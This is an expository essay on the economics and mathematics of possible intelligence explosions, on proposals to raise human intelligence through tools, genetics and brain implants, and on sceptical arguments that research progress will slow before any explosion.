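Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, thinks growth equations with p above 1 should be judged by how well they fit the period before t*. Economists have often rejected these equations as unrealistic because no real quantity becomes infinite. Sandberg thinks this is a mistake, since the equations of gravity also contain singularities and physicists still use them wherever they fit, taking the singularities as signs of where the equations stop applying.

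### Models in which machines speed up their own improvement

The simplest model of a speed explosion starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. Suppose AI systems take over the work of improving computers, and each doubling still needs two years of work at the original speed. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The total time in years, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, approaches 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, this is growth with p = 2.

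Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits this model to Solomonoff, though Solomonoff's own version was more detailed. In 1985 the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that the speed of this decline would be proportional to the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines of equal ability. Let c be that size, with the human community as 1, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. If R is the yearly spending on AI, then

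dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac,

where A is a constant chosen so that x doubles every four years while c stays at 1. Spending adds machines, and the additional machines make computing cheaper, so the same spending buys even more of them.

Solomonoff measured R by what the money would buy at the starting price. If a year's spending bought as much computing as the whole human community represents, he calculated that c would reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51 years, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. He expected the equations to fail before then, because they assume that engineers will keep finding new technologies to replace exhausted ones. He still thought c could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case, enough to bring a century's worth of inventions in one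 year.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec tried several assumptions about how knowledge affects computer speed. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by a fixed factor. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, speed becomes infinite in a finite time, which is a singularity. Moravec admitted that the first assumption was too optimistic, because much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete. Under the weaker assumption that speed is proportional to knowledge, growth was only exponential, but assuming that speed grows as the square of knowledge again produced a singularity.

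In an exchange with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said that an exponent above 1 was hard to justify on theoretical grounds. He suggested that doubling a network's users doubles the number of people it serves but raises its value to each of them only logarithmically. That gives growth in proportion to A log A, which is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Sandberg finds a gap in Kurzweil's earlier model, which assumes that spending on computers grows at a fixed exponential rate. If better technology also made the economy grow faster, as seems likely, spending would respond to knowledge and the model would have a finite-time singularity.

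### An exponent from the economics of research

The speed models assume that each improvement needs the same amount of work, or they choose the exponent by hand. Ord shows how recent studies obtain it from semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In this theory research drives technological growth, but ideas get harder to find, so lasting growth needs a growing number of researchers. Its central equation is

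dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β).

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers working at once usually make less than twice the progress. β is positive and measures how much harder ideas get to find as A rises. If the number of researchers stays constant, A grows more slowly than exponentially, because the exponent on A, 1 − β, is below 1.

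Automation changes this because software can supply the researchers. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work a given amount of computing produces, and let C be the computing available. Then L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β),

which is the standard growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β. For example, λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5 give p = 1.3, while raising β to 1 gives p = 0.8. If C is constant it affects only k, so a larger stock of chips brings the singularity closer but cannot create one where p is below 1.

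Ord points out that this is a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion, because the machines become cheaper to run without becoming any smarter. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence. But the model assumes that more copies of the same researcher can keep solving harder problems, which Vinge's example of the dog gives us reason to doubt.

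### Two quantities with the same threshold

Ord uses r for the growth exponent, but other writers use it for a different quantity, the returns to research effort. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) defines the second quantity as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software counts as doubled when its efficiency doubles or when it makes an equally valuable gain in capability.

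They explain the threshold with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, it takes them three months. If the one after that needs eighteen, four researchers take four and a half months. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and the total approaches 8 months.

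If nobody duplicates work in this model, then λ = 1, r = 1/β and p = 2 − β, so p = 2 − 1/r.

| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Returns to research effort (r) | Growth exponent (p) | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.63 | 0.42 | 1.5 times |
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | the same |
| 1.5 times | 1.71 | 1.42 | 0.75 times |
| 1.26 times | 3 | 1.67 | 0.63 times |

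The values of r and p are equal only at 1, where the workforce grows exactly as fast as the difficulty of the work. (If researchers do duplicate one another's work and their number grows steadily, r becomes λ/β, and both r and p still exceed 1 when λ exceeds β.) Elsewhere they can differ widely, because p stays below 2 in this model however large r becomes. Anyone who mistook an r of 3 for a growth exponent of 3 would predict the singularity in a third of the correct time.

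Progress can be fast even below the threshold. Eth and Davidson consider a case with r = 0.7, in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With r = 3 and the same first doubling time of 30 days, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days and so on, and infinitely many would fit into about 81 days. Researchers have estimated r from past progress in software, but sceptics dispute whether those estimates would still hold after full automation.

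### Why the generation time matters

Under the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this results from the formula modellers chose. If capability grows at a rate f(A) that is always positive, each small gain takes a time equal to its size divided by f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ upwards. A finite-time singularity exists only if that integral is finite. It is finite for f(A) = A² but infinite for Kurzweil's A log A, which makes A grow doubly exponentially. When growth is continuous, only a narrow range of formulas makes A grow faster than exponentially yet stay finite at every date.

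Self-improvement happens in steps, however, because an AI system must finish a better system before the better system can start work. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², a capability that starts at 1 reaches infinity at time 1. If each generation instead adds the square of its own capability in a single step, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If every generation takes six months, capability is still finite after any number of years.

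Ord's main theorem states exactly when a singularity is possible. Let Tₙ be the time taken by the nth turn of the loop and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Then A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total;
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

If the times taken by the turns have no finite total, only finitely many turns fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite. If the gains have a finite total, capability never exceeds a fixed level, even after infinitely many turns. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many turns finish by a certain date, and capability passes every finite level before then. Chalmers's series of gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent has a finite total, so capability stays below a fixed level however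 quickly the generations follow one another.

A singularity requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their total is finite. If the nth generation takes 1/n of the time the first one took, the total grows without limit, though so slowly that after 12,000 generations it is still just under ten times the length of the first. There is then no singularity, even if each generation multiplies capability by an enormous factor. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of the first one's time instead, the total comes to about a hundred times the length of the first, and there is a singularity even if the gains in capability shrink as 1/n.

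Ord warns against confusing the generation time with the doubling time. If each system improves on the last by a growing factor, the average doubling time over a year can shrink from a month to a week to a day, even though each new system still takes a year to build. A shrinking doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that infinitely many generations could follow in a finite time.

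Ord considers it very unlikely that the time each round of improvement takes could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can take just seconds to rewrite the software it uses to operate tools, but this changes only a small part of the system and would soon stop helping. Better pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Eth and Davidson accept that training time is an obstacle but think that AI researchers could shorten it repeatedly by making training more efficient. Ord replies that training time would eventually reach a minimum that further research could not reduce.

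If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month and a half, the first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months in total. The sixth takes another 1.5 months, so the computers are 64 times as fast as at the start on the date when speed in the original model becomes infinite. From then on, speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 256 a year. It never becomes infinite, so there is no singularity, but few people living through that growth would notice the difference.

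### What the models measure

All these models treat A as a number, but there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Ord illustrates the problem with chess, where a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, so their odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially. Chalmers had similarly noticed that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricted it to scales that match people's ordinary judgements of intelligence.

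A finite-time singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale than exponential growth. If A goes to infinity at a certain date, its logarithm goes to infinity at the same date. But some measures can reach infinity without an extraordinary change in the system. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. That time becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, but the same change measured as reliability is only a rise to 100 per cent. He applies the same reasoning to the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR sets, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

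Short-run measurements cannot show whether a singularity will occur either. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. Under the standard equation, this would indicate a singularity, but if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability follows e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future course of growth, so Ord treats measured returns above 1 as limited evidence that one will occur. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which are easier to define than intelligence.

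### Where an explosion would stop

Ord expects any explosion to end, but not necessarily at the highest intelligence that physics allows. Silicon chips and neural networks may have limits well below that level. Training data contain little of the knowledge that people rarely put into words, and the first self-improving system might have flaws that its successors inherit. Even a perfect reasoner would need to run experiments, and it could not reliably predict a chaotic system.

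He thinks a plausible explosion would have several phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of that research, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again but much steeper than before, provided that each generation improves on the last by a constant factor. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches whatever limit applies. A model with a finite-time singularity could describe the second phase well but be wrong about the later ones.

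Even without a singularity, people worried about the speed of change would still have reason to worry. Ord notes that if automation made AI research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would then have a lead equal to several years of work at the human pace, and researchers studying how to control such systems would have a tenth of the time to do it.

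## The case for raising human intelligence instead of being surpassed

Good assumes in his argument that machines will improve while people stay much as they are. Advocates of enhancement want people to improve as well. They see better tools, and perhaps better brains, as the way humans continue their evolution, and they hope that whatever surpasses today's humans will still include humans. Kurzweil proposes a merger with machines. Other proposals are older, and most do not involve putting robots in the bloodstream, as his does.

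### Engelbart's programme

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the American engineer Douglas Engelbart treated a working person as one part of a system that also includes artefacts, language, methods of working, and the training that lets someone use all three. An untrained person with a normal brain can't drive through traffic or request a library book, so most of what an educated adult can do already depends on this system. Engelbart wanted to add computers to it and redesign all of it. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he defined augmenting the intellect as making people more capable of approaching, understanding and solving complex problems.

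He thought intelligence came from organisation, and he did not plan to raise inborn intelligence. In his view, evolution had produced intelligence by arranging nerve cells that are not intelligent on their own. People then organised their own abilities, together with words and tools, into a further layer, which he called a "synthetic extension" of the natural one. In that sense, he wrote, people had been developing artificial intelligence for centuries.

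Engelbart described how people's ways of handling concepts had developed in stages. Humans first handled concepts in their heads, then learned to use symbols for them, so that a shepherd could remember the number 27 instead of what 27 sheep looked like. Later they wrote the symbols down, with a stick in sand or a pencil on paper. Computers, which can rearrange symbols automatically, would be the next stage. He suspected that each new way of handling symbols changes how people think as well as how fast they write.

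Engelbart tested this suspicion in reverse by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, anyone in a hurry had to write larger letters, and the hand soon tired. If every pencil had been that heavy, he argued, people would have written fewer long arguments, and businesses and governments would have kept different records. The experiment shows that a bad tool hinders writing, but it is weaker evidence that a better tool improves thought. Engelbart also imagined a typewriter that could copy and reorder passages from old drafts. Word processors now do this, but it is hard to say how much better people reason as a result.

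### Where a mind stops

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a tool a person thinks with, such as a notebook, can be part of the mind. In the computer game Tetris, for example, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in the head takes about a second. Choosing and pressing the button that rotates it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, and players often press it to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant did the rotating, most people would call it thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to call the same step anything else when it happens on a screen.

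Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so they conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. They answer the objection that someone could steal the notebook by pointing out that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. They also suggest that the recent intellectual explosion in human evolution may have come as much from language, which lets people spread thinking into the world, as from changes inside the brain.

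Otto's case meets four conditions. He rarely acts without the notebook, he can consult it easily, he trusts what he finds there automatically, and he accepted each entry when he wrote it. An AI assistant may meet the first two. It doesn't meet the third if its user is careful about trusting its answers, and it fails the fourth because it supplies answers the user has never seen. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth condition is necessary, so an assistant that someone trusted completely might count as part of their mind. But their argument only concerns where a mind's boundary lies, and a mind made of one human and one very capable machine could be superhuman even if the human contributed almost nothing.

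### Amplifying people instead of building rivals

Vinge considered intelligence amplification the easier route because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans. Engineers could build on a working mind without first understanding it fully. He reckoned that in 1993 someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He therefore proposed research on teams of people and computers, on better ways for groups to work over networks, and on direct links to the brain.

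Vernor Vinge had hoped to find that raising human intelligence was the safer route, but he was disappointed. Amplifying individuals would create what he called "a rather sinister elite", because their ancestors had competed to the death for millions of years. A mind built from nothing might be kinder. This concession is awkward for advocates of enhancement, whose case rests partly on the idea that people can trust an improved human more than a machine.

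In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the transhumanist philosopher David Pearce argues that people should rewrite the genes behind their moods and motives as well as those behind their intellect. He considers unmodified human nature the largest underlying threat to the future, given how readily men kill and what weapons they now have. He also doubts that digital computers are conscious or are becoming so. If he is right, a superintelligent machine would lack the conscious experience he values most, and only the biological descendants of humans could supply it.

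Pearce expects a form of recursive self-improvement in which adults edit their own genes, after simulating the changes with AI, and then use their improved minds to design further edits. He acknowledges that a proper human trial of such an edit would take decades and that genes have side effects. Researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning, and the mice learned better but also became more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person could offset this with a second edit that dulls pain. That might work, but someone would have to discover the effects of each additional edit in a living body.

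### Why evolution did not provide it

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose testing an enhancement for likely side effects by asking why humans have not already evolved it. If more of an ability would be beneficial and selection could easily have produced it, its absence suggests a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of answer: the trade-offs have changed since humans evolved, people want something that selection does not favour, or selection could not have produced the enhancement.

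Mathematical ability can serve as an example throughout. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, so there was little selection for greater ability. Selection would have favoured other traits, such as alertness to predators. The brain circuits that handle number appear to be closely linked to those that handle space and attention, and someone absorbed in an abstract problem is slow to notice movement at the edge of vision. A drug that improved concentration at the expense of peripheral awareness would have been dangerous for hunter-gatherers but might be useful to people who work at desks.

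The brain's energy use is also less of a constraint than it once was. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. An intervention that allowed more mental effort by burning more calories would have been a net disadvantage when food was scarce, but many people would now welcome it. Caesarean sections have likewise loosened the limit that the birth canal puts on the size of a baby's head.

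Suppose that none of this is true, and that more mathematical ability would still reduce the number of children people have. It might be good for them anyway, because it helps them earn a living or because they enjoy mathematics. But Bostrom and Sandberg require more than a preference for the change. The proposer must be able to say how it would reduce reproduction, and must judge that effect acceptable. Some people would accept having fewer children because they prefer to study. If nobody can say why people would have fewer children, the cause could be a serious illness.

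The remaining answer is that selection could not do it, or has not had time. The first explanation is only partial, because although evolution could not have put a silicon chip in the skull, it might have improved calculation by some other means. Lack of time is more convincing. By one calculation, a mutation that raises reproductive success by 10 per cent takes 92 generations, or 2,300 years, to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent, it takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years. Writing is only about 5,500 years old, or 220 generations, so a gene that gave a small advantage by improving reading or calculation would still be rare.

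Mathematical ability therefore passes the test for more than one reason. Passing removes one reason to doubt an enhancement, but it does not show that any particular drug or edit works. Stimulants that replace sleep do less well because sleep does more than save energy, and nobody fully understands its other functions. The test is most useful for challenging claims that an enhancement would have no drawbacks.

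### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection does not require inventing new genes. A couple produces several embryos through in vitro fertilisation, a laboratory reads their DNA, and the parents choose the one with the highest predicted IQ for implantation. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) modelled the gain in IQ, assuming that the genetic potential of embryos from the same parents varies with a standard deviation of 7.5 points and that the laboratory can read it accurately. The average gain is then 7.5 points multiplied by the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo in a group exceeds the group's mean on average.

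Real predictors of intelligence are imperfect. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Lin (2026) reports in *What do polygenic scores really predict?* that such scores explain up to 18 per cent of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes. Only about half the variation in scores occurs between children of the same parents. With an IQ standard deviation of 15 points, the predictable part of the difference between embryos has a standard deviation of 15 × √(0.18/2), or 4.5 points.

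| Embryos | Gain if the laboratory reads all the genetic differences | Gain if the score explains 18 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 14.6 |

Each additional embryo adds less than the one before. In the ideal case, going from 10 to 100 embryos adds about as much as going from 2 to 10, and few couples have even ten to choose from. The right-hand column also somewhat overstates the gain, because scores usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, whose family backgrounds differ too.

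Other estimates fall in the same range. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculates that common genetic variants can explain at least a third of the variance in existing test scores, which would limit the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 9 points. *How to Make Superbabies* puts the benefit of one commercial service at 3 to 7 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos, and notes that a person's scores on two sittings of the same test can differ by 8.

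That comparison explains why parents might never notice the gain in one child, but if every child in a population gained 6 points, the share with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 215. Any effect on science would come from having more such people. A gain that widespread would require nearly everyone to use IVF, and doctors don't recommend this kind of selection. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer risk scores, advises against using polygenic screening on its own as a routine way to choose embryos, partly because nobody has established the long-term effects on children's health.

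Shulman and Bostrom expected effects that were "significant (but likely not drastic)" over the following half-century. Better prediction has since brought practice closer to their model but has not changed that conclusion.

### The narrow channel out of the brain

A link between brain and computer would take effect within a person's lifetime. Vinge guessed in 1993 that even 100 bits per second (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice) would greatly help people disabled by strokes, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second.

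| Channel | Approximate rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|
| Expert typist, 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Ordinary conversation, 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Speech implant, 62 words a minute (2023) | 5 |
| Cursor control by Neuralink's first patient (2024) | 8 |

The figures for words assume five letters per word and about one bit per letter, since English is so predictable that most letters add little information. The cursor figure comes from a clicking test, so the comparison is rough. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) describes the speech implant, which turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text with about one word in four wrong. These devices have restored abilities that people had lost to illness or injury, but none lets a person communicate faster than a healthy person can type.

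Better electrodes will raise the rates, but the electrodes may not be the main limit. Zheng and Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), estimate that human behaviour, from typing to solving puzzles, runs at about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in around a billion. If the bottleneck is in how the brain decides and attends, the extra capacity of a faster connection would go mostly unused, and Zheng and Meister suggest that a telephone would work nearly as well as the electrodes.

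Their estimate covers what people do with the brains they have. Vinge anticipated that a brain that grew up with a fast connection might learn to use it differently. He thought that pushing a grid of receivers into an adult brain would achieve little, and proposed experiments on animal embryos in which the grid is present while the brain forms. A merger like Kurzweil's seems to need this kind of early connection, which brings back the wait for a child to grow up.

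### Human-computer teams in chess

Chess is the one field where people have tried amplifying human intelligence with computers for long enough to see the result. In 1993, when programs could already beat almost everyone, Vinge proposed tournaments for teams of one human and one computer, to find out whether a team could play better than the program alone.

Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, took up a similar idea in 1998, a year after the computer Deep Blue had beaten him. He had beaten Veselin Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but when each played with a computer beside him, they drew 3–3. The computers prevented the blunders that usually let the stronger player win. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won. They beat grandmasters who also had computers, because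 they were better at deciding which program to consult and which lines to examine further. Engelbart had predicted this kind of gain, from method and training more than from talent.

Teams of humans and chess programs were still ahead in 2014, when they won 53 games to the programs' 42 in a large open contest. The programs kept improving and left the humans less and less to correct, though no single match marks the end of the teams' advantage. In top correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, most games are now draws. A player who overrules the program is more likely to be wrong than right. Humans seem to have kept contributing for about two decades after a machine first beat the champion.

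*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, suggests that this pattern is not peculiar to chess. Human-AI teams did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to gain when the human was the stronger partner and to lose when the AI was, presumably because people overruled good advice. Most of these experiments involved choosing among fixed options, and in chess the rules set the goal. In research or business, people also decide what is worth doing. Whether they should keep that role is a separate ethical question.

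### What assistants do to the people who use them

Engelbart's kind of amplification counts as a success if the person and the tool do better together. But people can correct a tool only if they can still notice its mistakes, so it also matters what happens to their skills once the tool is gone.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Some pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave teachers' hints and withheld answers, and some with only their books. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised marks by 48 per cent and the tutoring version by 127 per cent. In an exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent below those who had used only books. Pupils who had used the tutoring version scored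 about the same as those with only books, despite their much higher marks in practice.

Adults learning a skill for work show a similar loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The assisted group was not significantly faster at the tasks. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things scored higher than those who had it write the code.

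An AI assistant built for teaching can improve learning. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues had 194 Harvard physics students take one lesson from an AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. Half took the AI lesson first. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, an effect of at least 0.7 standard deviations. They were tested soon after the lessons, so the study provides little evidence of what they remembered months later.

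Established experts may lose skill too, though the evidence is weaker. Four Polish clinics introduced AI that points out growths during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before and 22.4 per cent after. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

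Together, the experiments support amplification only where designers make the user do some of the thinking. Many commercial assistants do the thinking for the user, since people usually want the answer. All the studies also used systems much weaker than those of late 2026. A more reliable assistant would make fewer errors, so users would get less practice at catching them.

### Twenty-five years against a few months

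The most serious difficulty for the biological routes is what Ord calls generation time, which is about 25 years for humans. Even perfect selection from ten embryos would add only 11.5 IQ points per generation, or less than half a point a year. An AI company that finishes a better model every six months would produce fifty in 25 years.

Advocates of human enhancement have tried to shorten the cycle in which each generation improves the next. *Iterated embryo selection* describes a procedure that Carl Shulman first proposed in 2009. A laboratory selects the best embryos, turns cells from them into eggs and sperm, combines these into new embryos, and selects again. Several generations of selection would take a fraction of the length of one childhood and could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations. The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Even if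 the procedure worked, the resulting baby would need some twenty years to grow up and learn a science.

Pearce concedes that gains from editing embryos would build up over generations. He expects this to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and says it would not amount to a biological singularity. He answers that adults could edit themselves, and that every advance in AI would help them do it faster. But living tissue would still need time to grow and respond, and people would still have to wait to see whether a change was safe.

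Tools avoid this problem because a person can use a new model on the day it comes out, so an augmented human improves as often as the AI does. This is the best reply from advocates of enhancement, but it has the same weakness as Kurzweil's merger, since only the machine part improves. Evidence from classrooms suggests that the human part may even get slightly worse. A person working with an AI outperforms the AI alone only while the person contributes something the AI lacks. Engelbart had the more modest aim of helping people understand problems that were too complex for them, and a person can benefit from that help long after the machine has become the better thinker.

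## The case that progress will slow before any explosion

The growth models produce an explosion only if each improvement in AI helps enough with the next, many times in a row. Sceptics doubt that this would last, and the philosopher David Thorstad makes their case most systematically in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only how fast they would improve afterwards, so the arrival of very capable AI does not refute him.

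### The size of the claim

Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Its advocates usually assume hyperbolic growth, as in a model from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim starts out improbable and needs very strong evidence. It isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible, or that something has grown that way for a while. A famous 1960 model projected that world population would reach infinity in 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

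In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky uses the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a precedent. Humans can do things that chimpanzees could not even recognise as solutions to a problem, so large gaps in intelligence are possible and have large effects. But that gap took millions of years to open, so we can infer little from it about speed.

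Thorstad's demand for evidence has less force against slower versions of the hypothesis. He calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he considers this too slow for an explosion. But Chalmers allowed decades for the step from AI+ to superintelligence, and people living through such growth would probably not consider it slow.

### Ideas that get harder to find

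Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that no one restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty drugs approved by US regulators. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2017 paper by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues. They define research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers who produce it. To count researchers, they divide research spending by the average income of highly educated workers.

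Their best-known example is Moore's law. Chip density doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, which is continuous growth of 35 per cent a year. Over the same period, research effort at the main semiconductor firms and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in 1971. If researchers had stayed as productive as they were in 1971, chip density would have been doubling every 40 days by 2014.

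Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions measuring progress in doublings. A chip in 2014 was about three million times as dense as one in 1971, so the later doublings added far more transistors. Measured by density added per researcher, productivity rose about 160,000-fold. Neither measure is wrong, but doublings track proportional growth, while added density tracks absolute growth.

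A more important reply for AI concerns the workforce. Semiconductor firms had to hire their extra researchers because better chips did not supply them. In the earlier toy model of automated AI research, better software supplies more researchers, so progress slows only if each doubling needs more than twice as much work as the last. The figures from Bloom and colleagues can be put in the same form, since chip density doubled about 21.5 times in 43 years.

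| What counts as research effort | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Extra research needed for each new doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow measure, adjusted for each firm's share of semiconductor patents | 8 times | 10 per cent |
| Main estimate | 18 times | 14 per cent |
| Broad measure | 26 times | 16 per cent |
| Intel and AMD only | 352 times | 31 per cent |

On every measure, the extra work needed for each doubling is far below the 100 per cent at which progress would start to slow. Chip density, the most famous example of falling research productivity, would therefore allow an explosion if each doubling also doubled the number of researchers. In practice, denser chips must be manufactured before they can add AI researchers, and software may not follow the same pattern.

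Other fields look much worse. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity in the US economy has fallen by about 5.1 per cent a year since the 1930s. If the economy's productivity grew by 2 per cent a year, it doubled every 35 years, and each doubling needed about six times as much research as the last. A research workforce that only doubled each time could not sustain that growth. The objection is therefore stronger if AI research is more like the wider economy than like chip design.

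Thorstad accepts that AI could avoid one cause of falling research productivity, the growing amount that people must learn before they can contribute. But he says that fishing-out is a feature of the problems themselves, so a new kind of researcher cannot remove it. This is true, but more researchers can still make up for it if their number grows fast enough. Thorstad warns that even a small decline in productivity compounds into a large one over many cycles of improvement. Growth in the workforce also compounds, and he doesn't estimate which would be faster.

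### Bottlenecks and physical limits

An AI system could be excellent at research and still have to wait for steps it can't speed up. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest cannot be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can quickly make all of these thousands of times more efficient.

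Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks would waste much of any gain in speed. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but whose experiments still run on ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster. A bottleneck therefore limits acceleration, but progress may still be far faster than today's. The bottleneck argument is strong against Bostrom's "fast" scenario, in which superintelligence emerges within minutes, hours or days, and much weaker against a tenfold acceleration.

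Physical limits would stop growth eventually. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together produces heat that is hard to remove, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Yudkowsky agrees that growth must end when matter and usable energy run out. But he objects to treating a limit as a reassurance, because a limit can be far above present levels, just as a supernova's temperature is finite but extremely high. The human brain, for example, runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level thought on far less power than a data centre uses.

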